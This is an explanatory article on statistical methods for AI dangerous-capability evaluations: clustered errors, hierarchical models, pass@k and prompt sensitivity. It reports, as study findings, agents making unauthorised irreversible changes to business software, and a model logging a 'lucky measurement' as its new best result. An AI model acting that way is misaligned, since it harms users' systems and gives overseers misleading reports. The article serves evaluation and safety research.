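| Protocol | Correct answers out of 4 | Difference from 2.4 | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1.6 | 2.56 |
| B | 4 | 1.6 | 2.56 |
| C | 3 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| D | 1 | −1.4 | 1.96 |
| E | 0 | −2.4 | 5.76 |

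The usual formula ignores the grouping and gives a standard error of 11.0 points. Miller recommends a *clustered standard error* instead:

√(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

Here SE is the usual standard error, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every pair of different questions i and j in the same cluster, counted in both orders. If two questions in a cluster tend to be right or wrong together, the product of their deviations from s̄ is usually positive, which increases the standard error. If the questions are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out, and the result is close to the usual standard error.

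A quicker calculation gives almost exactly the same standard error. The square root of the sum of the squared differences in the table, divided by the number of questions, is √13.2/20, or 18.2 points. The interval widens from 39%–81% to 24%–96%. The variance is 2.75 times as large as the usual formula implies, so these 20 questions carry about as much information as seven independent ones.

The same calculation works for repeated runs. In the earlier example with five runs of 20 items, treating each item as a cluster gives a standard error of 9.8 points, close to the 10.1 points for generalised accuracy.

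Clustering can matter even for a very large test. DROP is a reading test with thousands of questions, many of which share a passage. Using results from Anthropic's models, Miller found a clustered standard error about three times the usual one. On another reading test, RACE-H, the difference was only 10%. The size of the correction depends on how similar the questions in a cluster are, so evaluators have to measure it.

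The clustered formula is itself unreliable with few clusters. Five protocols give only five independent results from which to estimate how much protocols vary. An ordinary t-interval for the five averages accounts for this and runs from 4% to 116%, so five protocols give almost no information about how the model would do on a sixth. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated clustered questions and found that intervals from both the usual and the clustered formulas had too little coverage on small tests.

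*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect of drawing test problems from few sources, using mathematics problems made from templates. Each template produces many versions of one problem with different names and numbers. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, the standard deviation of the score between samples was 2.7 points. When they came from 10 templates with 10 versions each, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The usual intervals were equally wide in both cases, so their coverage fell from 99% to 51%. Resampling whole templates raised coverage to only 85%, because there were so few templates to resample.

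Qiu's solution is to estimate the similarity within clusters from other data. If each cluster has m questions and ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

which survey statisticians call the *design effect*. An evaluator can estimate ρ from a pilot or from earlier models' results, then multiply the width of the usual interval by the square root of the design effect. With pilot data on 15 other questions, this raised coverage on the concentrated mathematics tests to between 93% and 98%.

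ρ can differ widely between tests. It was about 0.74 for the mathematics templates and 0.037 for coding tasks from the same software project. Twenty questions on five protocols would be worth about six independent questions at the first value and 18 at the second. An institute that has already run a weapons-related test on a dozen models probably has the data to estimate ρ for that test. Qiu found that results from 10 earlier systems were enough to predict the extra noise for a typical new system on the coding tasks, though individual systems varied.

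This also affects how specialists should spend their time. Writing four more questions about a familiar protocol is easier than finding a new protocol, but the extra questions add very little if ρ is high.

### Hierarchical models

Real test data often have several layers of grouping: runs within items, items within topics, and topics within domains such as biology or cyber. A *hierarchical model* describes all of the layers at once. (The "model" here is a set of equations, not the AI.)

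The first step is to give each AI model an ability and each item a difficulty. The chance of success depends on the gap between them:

log-odds of success = ability − difficulty

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value while p stays between 0 and 1. If ability equals difficulty, the log-odds are 0 and the chance of success is 50%. The chance rises to 73% on an item one unit easier and falls to 27% on an item one unit harder.

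Educational testing has long used equations like this, in what is called *item response theory*. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to multiple-choice questions about hazardous chemistry and biology, and estimated the ability of each of 12 commercial models, with a standard error. Unlike a plain percentage, these estimates account for the different information that hard and easy questions provide.

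The second step is to assume that the item difficulties come from a common distribution, usually a bell curve, and to estimate its average and spread from the data. This spread plays the same role as the between-item variance in the earlier formulas. Topics and domains can have their own distributions at a higher level of the model.

The third step, *partial pooling*, follows from the second. Each item's estimate moves towards the average for its group, and it moves further when there is less data on that item. Suppose the average success rate in a topic is 60%, and the spread between items gives that average the weight of four attempts. If the model solves an item in 2 of 2 runs, the estimate is (2 + 2.4)/(2 + 4), or 73%, rather than 100%. If it solves another item in 20 of 20 runs, the estimate is 93%, because 20 successes are much less likely to be luck than two.

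Finally, the fitted equations give a range of plausible abilities and difficulty distributions. Averaging the chance of success over the whole difficulty distribution estimates generalised accuracy, with an interval that reflects the uncertainty from all the layers.

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) recommend AISI's statistical framework, *HiBayES*, for evaluations including those with fewer than 20 data points. They argue that conventional statistical tests discard information by averaging results first. An average of two runs then counts as much as an average of 20, although the second is much more reliable.

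The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* announcement summarises tests of the framework in three situations. In one, a single model took several benchmarks with different numbers of items. A conventional comparison would have required padding the smaller sets or discarding data from the larger ones, but the hierarchical model needed neither. In another, the framework was used to compare two models across several topics. It found differences similar to those from conventional tests and gave more detail about the uncertainty.

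The third situation was closest to a dangerous-capability test. Several models attempted GAIA, the agentic benchmark from the previous section, with different amounts of reasoning effort. They solved many tasks either always or never. A binomial model, which assumes one success rate for all tasks of a given kind, fitted these results poorly. A *beta-binomial* model, which lets the rate vary from task to task, fitted better. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) extends this approach by mixing several Beta distributions. Its estimates from five runs per task closely matched a reference based on 80.

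These results are encouraging, but the AISI team used public benchmarks, where nobody knows a model's true ability, so a better fit does not prove that an interval has the right coverage.

Partial pooling can also hide a dangerous capability. Suppose a model is weak at most biology topics but unusually strong at one dangerous step, for which the test has only three items. If it solves all three but averages 20% elsewhere, and the average again counts as four attempts, the pooled estimate for that step is 54%, which is much too low if the strength is real. Evaluators should report the raw result (3 of 3) beside the pooled one.

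### What NIST found with 22 models

In NIST's report AI 800-3, published in February 2026, Keller and colleagues tested a version of this method called a *generalised linear mixed model*, or GLMM. They used simulated data and results from 22 leading language models on three public benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in several languages).

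The GLMM gave similar estimates of generalised accuracy to a simple average of the scores, and its estimates were correct in the simulations, where the true values were known. The simple average gave valid intervals for generalised accuracy, but they were the widest of the three kinds NIST compared. Running each question several times narrowed the intervals somewhat, and using the GLMM narrowed them further.

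A GLMM gains its extra precision by making assumptions that a simple average doesn't, such as that item difficulties follow a particular curve. NIST therefore limits its claim to statistical models that are "well specified", meaning that their assumptions are about right. An evaluator can check some of these assumptions against the data, which is easier with 22 AI models and a large benchmark than with one AI model and 20 items. Arawjo says that Keller and colleagues themselves note that very small benchmarks limit the usefulness of any method that doesn't use a prior.

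The difficulty estimates also showed that chemistry questions on GPQA-Diamond were harder for the models than physics or biology questions. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models, and NIST notes that the labels may not be accurate for people either. The weak relationship is a problem for dangerous-capability tests, because evaluators may want to argue that a model lacks expert-level skill if it failed the "expert-level" items.

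### How much depends on the prior

The main objection to Bayesian methods is that, with few items, the result depends heavily on what the evaluator assumed. The two priors in the table above gave similar intervals for 18 of 20, but both were deliberately vague. A sceptical evaluator might expect the model to solve about 30% of items, and give that expectation as much weight as 10 items. With that prior, Beta(3, 7), the 95% interval for 18 of 20 is 53% to 85%, compared with 70% to 97% for the uniform prior.

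The disagreement mostly disappears with more data. For 18 of 20, the sceptic's average estimate is 70% and the uniform prior gives 86%. For 180 of 200, they are 87% and 90%. A developer who wanted a low score could therefore get one from a small test by choosing the prior, and could describe the choice as expert judgement. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators have to choose a prior, but consider it an advantage that the assumption is explicit.

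Bowyer and colleagues respond to the objection by using vague priors, so that the data almost entirely determine the result. Their main simulations somewhat favored this approach, because they drew the true success rates from the same uniform distribution that they used as the prior. Bayesian intervals automatically have the right average coverage when the prior exactly matches the process that generates the data. They therefore repeated the simulations with true rates clustered around 17%, 50% or 83%, while keeping the uniform prior. The intervals became too wide for small tests, which is a fairly harmless error here, and coverage generally stayed at least as good as with the usual formula.

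Even with a vague prior for the success rate, a hierarchical model also needs a prior for the spread between clusters. With five protocols, the data contain little information about that spread, so the prior can largely determine the width of the interval. The model also assumes a shape for the distribution of task difficulties. A bell curve could fit badly if most tasks are either always or never solvable, and 20 items may be too few to reveal the poor fit.

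Evaluators can address this objection with a sensitivity check. They fix the main prior before seeing the results, then repeat the analysis with a few reasonable alternatives, such as a wider spread between topics or a different shape for the distribution of difficulties, and report how far the interval moves. If the conclusion stays the same, the objection is much weaker. If it changes, the test was too small to answer the question without relying on the assumptions.

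A Wilson interval, widened for clustering, is a useful comparison even when the main analysis is hierarchical. If the hierarchical interval is much narrower, the extra precision is justified when it comes from data on other models or related topics, but a confident prior justifies it only if the people making the decision share that prior.

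## Scores built from many attempts

Most of the scores discussed so far are averages over attempts, which can understate the risk of misuse. If a model breaks into a network once in 10 attempts and an attacker can make 50, the attacker will almost certainly get in. Evaluators therefore often report *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

### When an attacker can retry

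If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A 10% chance per attempt becomes 41% with five attempts and 88% with 20. To benefit from this, an attacker has to survive the failures, have the resources for repeated attempts and be able to tell when one has worked.

Retries help an attacker much less when failed attempts can alert defenders. Suppose each attempt has a 30% chance of success, and each failure has a 50% chance of alerting defenders, who then block further attempts. Over five attempts, the chance of success is 46%, compared with 83% if nobody notices the failures. If each attempt has only a 1% chance of success and the detection risk is the same, the overall chance of success is at most about 2%, however many attempts the attacker plans.

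Current models are not especially stealthy. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which said in March 2026 that attacks by the models of the time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. Agents in the *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tests also left warning signals when they faced defences. But an attacker who doesn't care which organisation they hit can move on to another network after defenders catch them.

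The cost of retries varies widely. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a full-length run on a cyber range cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a much weaker model. If a model succeeds once in 300 attempts, 300 runs would cost an attacker about $25,500 at the higher price and under $400 at the lower one. In laboratory work, by contrast, a failed attempt can take weeks and use up scarce materials.

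Pass@5 counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds, which makes sense when the user can tell which attempt worked. An attacker who breaks into a network will know it, but someone with five laboratory protocols, one of which would work, may have no way to tell which. If they can only try one, their chance of success is the same as if the model had written a single protocol, so pass@5 is the wrong score for them. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested models that could submit answers repeatedly, with or without being told whether each answer was correct. This feedback helped most on hard expert questions and software bugs, where the model could use it to keep searching.

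Real attackers can also do better than the formula implies, because they learn from failures and keep what they have gained. An attempt that takes over half a network counts as a failure in pass@k, but the next attempt might start from there. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a fixed budget across separate attempts helped least on tasks with a persistent environment. They left cyber tasks out of that comparison, but a cyber range also has a persistent environment.

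### Estimating pass@k from 10 runs

AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview 10 attempts at The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack on a company network, with a budget of 100 million tokens each. The model completed the whole attack three times and averaged 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours.

If c of n runs on an item succeed, the usual estimate of pass@k is

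1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. To see why, imagine picking k of the n runs at random. There are C(n, k) possible selections, and C(n − c, k) of them contain only failures, so the fraction is the chance that all k runs failed. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, credit the estimator to a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues on models that write code.

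For five attempts at The Last Ones, the fraction is C(7, 5)/C(10, 5), or 21/252, so the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 0.92. Putting the observed 30% into 1 − (1 − p)^5 would give 0.83 instead. That shortcut underestimates pass@5 on average, while the estimator above is unbiased.

The uncertainty is much larger than the difference between these methods. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval for a single attempt runs from 7% to 65%. Since pass@k rises whenever p does, an evaluator can convert both limits with the formula:

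| Attempts (k) | Estimated pass@k | If p is 7% | If p is 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.995 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.50 | Over 0.999 |

So an attacker with five attempts at this network might fail most of the time or almost never. The estimate in the last row is the most misleading. It is exactly 1 because the data contain only seven failures, so every selection of eight or more runs includes a success, but the true chance could be about 50%. These figures also apply only to The Last Ones, which had no active defenders and no penalty for triggering alerts, so they can't show how much detection would limit retries.

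Doing more than k runs makes a pass@k estimate much more precise. With exactly k runs, the estimate is 1 if any run succeeds and 0 otherwise. Kazdan and colleagues give its variance as (1 − p)^n − (1 − p)^(2n), where p is the true success rate per run and n is the number of runs. If the true success rate is 30%, the standard error of pass@5 is 37 percentage points with five runs and 21 points with 10. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) derives the estimator's full distribution for any number of runs.

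With several items, evaluators need to estimate pass@k for each item and then average the estimates. Applying the pass@k formula to the average success rate can give a very different answer. If a model always solves half the items and never solves the rest, its average success rate and its pass@10 are both 50%, but the formula applied to that average would give 99.9%.

Some scores are pass@k scores but aren't labeled that way. Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 short cyber challenges "at least once", which is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. A model with a 10% chance of solving each challenge on any one attempt would solve about nine of the 22 at least once if it had five attempts at each, and about 19 if it had 20. Irregular gives average success rates for another set of tests, and those don't rise just because the evaluator ran the model more often.

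### What zero successes show

A model that fails every attempt might still succeed occasionally. To find the highest success rate that the data allow, an evaluator looks for the value of p at which n failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time. This means solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The bound is therefore roughly 3/n, a shortcut known as the *rule of three*.

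| Runs, all failures | Upper 95% bound | Rule of three | Chance of a success in 10 attempts at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% | 95% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 63% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% | 26% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% | 10% |

These bounds are one-sided, because the only concern is that the true rate might be higher. The upper end of the usual two-sided interval for 0 of 10 is 31%.

As the last column shows, 10 failures are compatible, at this confidence level, with a model that would succeed at least once in the next 10 attempts 95% of the time. The same is true for any number of attempts n, since the bound is the success rate at which n attempts produce at least one success 95% of the time. An evaluator who wants strong evidence that a determined attacker will fail therefore needs to run many more attempts than the attacker can make.

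A single clean run is even weaker evidence that a model is safe. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, repeatedly ran AI agents on 20 business-software tasks and checked whether they made unauthorised, irreversible changes. In the development runs, 13 combinations of model and task produced such damage at least once. For those combinations, a single run would have shown no damage 80% of the time on average. The real miss rate for risky combinations is probably higher, because those that rarely cause damage may have caused none in these runs and so been left out of the average.

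Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in that study, caused damage on one task, in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, an evaluator would need 18 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the damage at least once. The damage was accidental, but the same calculation applies to rare capabilities.

The bound only accounts for chance. Mythos Preview initially failed to complete Cooling Tower, an AISI range based on industrial control systems, but AISI notes that it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections. The result is therefore little evidence of how well it can handle industrial equipment, and more failures at the same point wouldn't have changed that. A newer snapshot completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

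A few successes don't give a precise rate either. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. If that means 2 of 300, the exact interval runs from 0.08% to 2.4%. The chance of at least one success in 100 similar attempts would then be between about 8% and 91%. Anthropic later found that Opus 4.6 could exploit only one of the flaws, and not reliably, so someone who already knew which one to target might succeed more often than the average.

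### Predicting rare successes

Evaluators can rarely afford thousands of runs, so researchers have tried to predict pass@k for large k from small samples.

Kazdan and colleagues fit a beta-binomial model, in which the items' success rates p follow a Beta distribution with parameters α and β. They estimate α and β from the data, and the predicted pass@k is then 1 minus the average of (1 − p)^k over that distribution. The method also allocates more attempts to items that the evaluated model has rarely or never solved, because these determine how pass@k changes at large k, whereas items with success rates of 25% and 75% are both almost certain to be solved within 100 attempts.

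They tested the method on 10,000 real attempts at each of roughly 100 to 200 problems, including mathematics, coding and harmful requests, and predicted pass@k for values of k up to 1,000. Its predictions were closer to the true values than those of two older methods. One of these extended a straight line on a logarithmic plot and sometimes predicted pass rates above 100%. The other consistently underestimated pass@k at large k, which is the more dangerous error in a safety test.

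The method assumes that every attempt is independent and has the same chance of success, so it doesn't cover an attacker who learns from failures. The researchers also acknowledge that a Beta distribution may not match the real spread of difficulty, and that they can't use their data to test predictions about success rates below about 1 in 10,000.

Estimates of pass@10 from single attempts depend heavily on the assumed spread of difficulty across items. Suppose a model attempts each item once and solves 20% of them. If it has a 20% chance on every item, its pass@10 is 89%. If it always solves a fifth of the items and never solves the others, its pass@10 is 20%. One attempt per item can't distinguish these cases, no matter how many items the test has.

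Singh and Singh (2026) proved a general version of this in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*. With n runs per item, a large enough set of items determines pass@k for k up to n. For larger k, the estimate depends on assumptions about how difficulty varies across items, except in special cases.

They then measured the ambiguity on four combinations of model and test, again with 10,000 attempts per problem. With 16 runs per problem and no other assumptions, the share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts was uncertain by a factor of between 1.5 and more than 2,600. A range from 0.001% to 2.6% unsolved is a 2,600-fold difference, but the model solves nearly all the problems either way. The ambiguity matters more if a model still fails many of the tasks.

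On school mathematics problems, the beta-binomial forecast understated the unsolved share by a factor of at least 85. The model solved each of 126 problems in more than 20% of attempts, but solved the remaining one in only 13 of 10,000. A smooth Beta curve fits a single hard problem like this badly. Here the error made the model look more capable than it was, but a different spread of difficulty could make a model look less capable.

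Singh and Singh also give a bound that doesn't assume any particular spread of difficulty. An evaluator calculates an exact interval, from a to b, for the share of items with no successes in n runs. The share still unsolved after k attempts is then between a^(k/n) and b. Suppose a model fails all 16 runs on 12 of 20 items, which gives an interval of 36% to 81%. With 160 attempts per item, pass@k could be anywhere from 19% to almost 100%. To make a narrow forecast from a small test, an evaluator therefore has to assume how difficulty varies across items.

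*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses the related problem that a developer tests a few hundred requests, but users will send many thousands, one of which may be unusually good at getting a harmful answer. For each test request, the researchers measured the probability p of a particular harmful answer and converted it to a score, −log(−log p). They fitted a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of how rare such scores were, then extended it to rarer requests. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, predicts a straight line for many distributions when the scores are high enough.

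The forecasts used 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. They were within a factor of 10 of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, equivalent to a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 on the same scale and was too low 72% of the time.

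The forecasts assume that future requests come from the same distribution as the test requests and that attackers don't adapt. Both assumptions are doubtful for a skilled attacker, so a low forecast is weak evidence of safety. The line also depends on only ten requests, and a different test set could have a different top ten.

Another approach is to make rare events more common during the test. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled from a modified model that produced harmful outputs more often, then corrected for the modification. Their results matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

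### Why the best score is too high

Evaluators sometimes report the highest score from several runs or several versions of a model. For its automated biology and chemistry tests of Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran multiple snapshots, including some without harmlessness safeguards, and reported the highest score on each test as an estimate of the model's ceiling.

Suppose four snapshots are equally able and their scores have independent errors that follow a bell curve. The highest score will on average be 1.03 standard errors above their true ability, because it is the one with the most favorable error. This bias is 0.56 standard errors with two snapshots and 1.54 with 10.

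The relevant standard error is for run-to-run noise, since all the snapshots are tested on the same items. In the earlier 20-item example, it was 5.5 percentage points with one run per item and 2.4 with five. Taking the best of four snapshots would therefore add about 6 points to the score with one run per item, or 2.5 with five. Extra runs are valuable here even though they do little to improve the estimate of generalised accuracy.

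Anthropic has good reasons for this practice. Missing a dangerous capability is usually worse than overestimating one, and a single snapshot might score badly because it refuses to answer or because training has temporarily weakened a skill. Snapshots can also differ a lot. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes an early version of Mythos Preview close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability and a much stronger version from April. Some public comparisons used the early version, which led people to underestimate the model that Anthropic's partners received. If the true differences between snapshots are much larger than the noise, the highest score is close to the ability of the best snapshot.

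Taking the best of several scores causes more trouble when evaluators compare generations of models. If two models are equally able, but one gets two tries and the other gets six, the one with six will appear better by about 0.7 standard errors on average. On the first of Anthropic's two long virology tasks, Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.79. A gap that small could easily come from luck or from testing more snapshots of one model than of the other.

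Unequal numbers of runs are less of a problem for averages. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, Anthropic ran Mythos Preview 10 times per challenge and three older models 30 times. Because it reported average success rates, the extra runs made the older models' scores more precise but gave them no advantage. If Anthropic had instead counted challenges solved at least once, a challenge with a 5% success rate per run would have had a 40% chance of counting as solved with 10 runs and a 79% chance with 30.

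AISI's charts for The Last Ones show average progress, with a shaded band from the worst run to the best. At the full budget, Mythos Preview had 10 runs and several older models had five. If scores follow a bell curve and the models are equally variable, the band for 10 runs will on average be about a third wider than the band for five. A later AISI chart includes a few curves for a model's best attempt alongside averages of 10 runs. The curves are clearly labelled, but a reader who compares their heights will overrate the models with best-attempt curves.

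Mythos Preview provided an extreme example when a user asked it to make some code run faster. After finishing the optimisation, it ran about 160 more experiments, mostly reruns of identical code. It described one in its notes as "same code, lucky measurement". The typical time was about 7.58 microseconds, but the model recorded an outlier of 7.473 as a new best. With 160 measurements from a bell curve, the fastest would on average beat the typical one by about 2.7 standard deviations, even if the code had not improved.

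Anthropic lists this among the model's shortcomings compared with its human researchers. But the same system card compares generations on another code-optimisation task by their "best speedup", which was 252 times for Opus 4.5, 190 for Opus 4.6 and 399 for Mythos Preview. The drop from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 may be partly luck, since an experimental harness raised Opus 4.6 to 427. Anthropic had people check the highest-scoring runs. These checks can catch cheating, which the best score is especially likely to include, but they can't remove luck. Anthropic did not use the speedups to decide whether the model had crossed a risk threshold.

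To avoid the bias while keeping most of the benefit of testing several snapshots, evaluators can use one set of runs to choose the strongest snapshot, then run that snapshot again and report only the new score. If they can't do new runs, they can publish every snapshot's score and the number of runs used for each, so that readers can estimate the bias.

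## Sensitivity to prompts, answer formats and test harnesses

A score can also change because the evaluator changed part of the test, such as the wording of the questions, the answer format, the available tools or the token limit. These changes might raise or lower the same model's score by more than 20 points.

### Two cases from one virology test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) asks a model to troubleshoot laboratory work. In spring 2025, OpenAI reported results in a single-answer format, where the model picks one option per question. Its new model o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, so o3 appeared to be no better than o1. SecureBio, which helped create the test, later ran both models in the format it recommends, where the model has to identify every correct answer. In that format, o1 scored 35% and o3 44%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) use this case in *What do model reports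 say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* to show why developers should report any departure from a test's standard method.

The multiple-response format is harder partly because it gives no partial credit. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes questions with four to ten statements, marked by exact match. If a model judges each of five statements correctly 81% of the time, independently of the others, it will get the whole question right 35% of the time (0.81⁵). At 85% per statement, that rises to 44%. A four-point improvement per statement would therefore be enough to produce o3's nine-point lead.

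Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may saturate at about 59%, so that a better model no longer scores higher. This is plausible, but OpenAI also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions. The tie could also be partly chance. On a test with 300 questions, a score of 59% has a standard error of 2.8 points, so the scores could easily be equal despite a real gap of a few points.

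The answer format also affects comparisons with people. Experts averaged 22.1% in the multiple-response format. Comparing that with o3's single-answer score would put o3 37 points ahead, but its lead was 22 points when both were tested in the multiple-response format.

The second case comes from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had updated its implementation of the VCT to support the thinking and effort settings of newer models, and this reversed the order of two older models:

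| Model | Old implementation | Updated implementation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the updated version. Anthropic judges that the two implementations are equivalent and that the deviations don't reflect meaningful differences in the capability it is worried about, which is helping people with basic technical training make known weapons.

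That seems right for the decision Anthropic had to make. Anthropic considers a VCT score notable if it reaches the expert average of 0.221, and all of these scores are more than twice that. But the VCT can't rank these models, because Mythos 5.1 scored one point below Mythos 5, while switching implementations moved the other scores by three or four.

Some of the movement could be run-to-run noise. With 300 questions, one run each and a within-item variance of 0.1, the difference between two runs of the same model would have a standard error of 2.6 points. Anthropic averages its scores over several trials, so noise is a less likely explanation. The new settings could also have helped one model more than the other.

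### Does wording still matter?

Early studies found that trivial changes in format could have large effects on results. Messing cites a 2024 study by Sclar and colleagues in which formatting alone moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. In another early example, changing the labels on answer options from letters to numbers completely reversed the ranking of four open models on a set of science questions.

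*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of this sensitivity came from the marking. Many older tests searched the model's output for an exact pattern, or compared the probabilities the model gave to each option without reading an answer. A model that expressed the right answer in an unexpected way got no credit. Hua and colleagues gave seven models the same questions with 12 prompt templates. On the same science benchmark, the scores of Gemma-2, a small model, had a standard deviation across prompts of 28 points with the rigid method and 0.5 points when another language model judged the answers.

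Marking software can also be stable if it recognises equivalent answers. On a mathematics benchmark with careful marking rules, scores varied about as little with software as with a language model judge. A judge can also be sensitive to its own prompt, and *JudgeSense* (2026) argues that evaluators need to measure this.

A model's average score can stay stable across prompts even when many of its answers to individual questions change between right and wrong. Human annotators checked Gemma-2's answers to 50 difficult science questions under all 12 prompts, and the model was always right or always wrong on only 52% of the questions. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) cites several other studies with the same pattern. These changes mostly cancel out over hundreds of questions, but they may not over 20.

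In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found that more recent models are still sensitive to how questions are written. They altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the right answers, then measured the largest drop in score within each type of alteration. Typos and other changes to individual words lowered Claude Opus 4.5's scores by up to 6.5 points on average and GPT-5's by up to 9.3. Paraphrasing lowered Opus 4.5's scores by only 0.4 points but GPT-5's by 5.7.

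The effects are likely to be smaller in a dangerous-capability test, for several reasons. Evaluators don't usually fill their questions with typos. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, while an evaluator looking for its full ability would let it reason more. Taking the worst of several alterations also exaggerates the drop, just as taking the best of several scores exaggerates ability. The researchers attribute more than 25% of the variance in the commercial models' results to the alterations, but they ran each version only once, so that figure includes run-to-run noise and is an upper bound.

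Messing's results help reconcile these findings. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, four reasonable prompts gave average scores between 83.9% and 85.3%, and differences between prompts accounted for only 2.7% of the score's variance. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many answers ran too long and were cut off. If Messing had counted the cut-off answers as wrong, the prompt's share of the variance would have risen to 70%. Ordinary rewording may therefore matter little on average for recent models, but a prompt that leads them to answer in the wrong format can badly distort a score.

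The choice of harness can affect scores more than the wording of the prompt. Messing also reanalysed 22,198 attempts by 17 models in six harnesses at Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Some models suited a particular harness better than others did, and this effect had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The published intervals accounted only for variation between repeated runs of the same tasks, and they did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. After Messing added the variation between tasks and harnesses, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

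### Putting prompts into the interval

To include this variation, an evaluator can write several reasonable prompts and treat them as a sample from all the prompts that a competent evaluator might have used. Statisticians call this treating the prompt as a *random effect*. With N items, V prompts and R runs of each item with each prompt, a simplified version of Messing's formula is

variance of the score = B/N + P/V + I/(NV) + W/(NVR)

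B and W are the between-item and within-item variances from before, except that B is now calculated from each item's success rate averaged over prompts. P is the variance in the model's overall score from prompt to prompt. I is the *interaction*, which is large if a prompt helps on some items and hurts on others. More items reduce the effect of the interaction, but only more prompts reduce the effect of P.

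Suppose a test has 20 items and the evaluator can afford 100 attempts. Let B be 0.13, I 0.02 and W 0.06, and let P be 0.0025, which means that the overall score has a standard deviation of 5 points across prompts. These are the standard errors in percentage points:

| Design | For these 20 items | For new items |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt, five runs, ignoring prompt variation | 2.4 | 9.0 |
| One prompt, five runs, including prompt variation | 6.4 | 10.3 |
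| Five prompts, one run with each | 3.6 | 8.8 |

The first row is what an evaluator would normally report. For the fixed set of items, including the choice of prompt more than doubles the error. Using five prompts instead of repeating one prompt five times removes much of that error without requiring more attempts, although someone has to write the extra prompts.

For a fixed set of items, the evaluator doesn't need to estimate the separate variances. Suppose five prompts give scores of 45%, 60%, 60%, 65% and 70%. The average is 60% and the standard deviation is 9.4 points, so the standard error is 9.4/√5, or 4.2 points. With only five prompts, the evaluator should use a t-interval, which runs from 48% to 72%. The evaluator should also report the range of scores, 45% to 70%, because a reader may care about the score on a particular prompt. For new items, a hierarchical model with prompts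 as an extra layer can estimate all the variances together.

A pilot should run each prompt more than once. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that with a single run per prompt, ordinary sampling noise can look like an effect of the wording. The prompts also need to measure the same thing, so Messing requires them to keep the same task, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method. The VCT's two formats would fail this requirement, so an evaluator should report o3's 59% and 44% as results from two different tests rather than averaging them.

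### Tuning for the best prompt

The average score over reasonable prompts estimates what a typical competent user would get. A determined attacker may try many prompts and keep the best one, so evaluators often do the same to estimate the highest score the model can reach. For assessing misuse, this estimate is often more useful than the average.

*CT0* (2026), a report on a cybersecurity model, accepts scores of this kind as upper bounds for risk decisions but objects to comparing them with other scores. For example, OpenAI's reports on its GPT-5 models give results on hacking challenges as pass@12. Another developer's single-attempt score with a fixed budget would look much worse even if the models were equally able.

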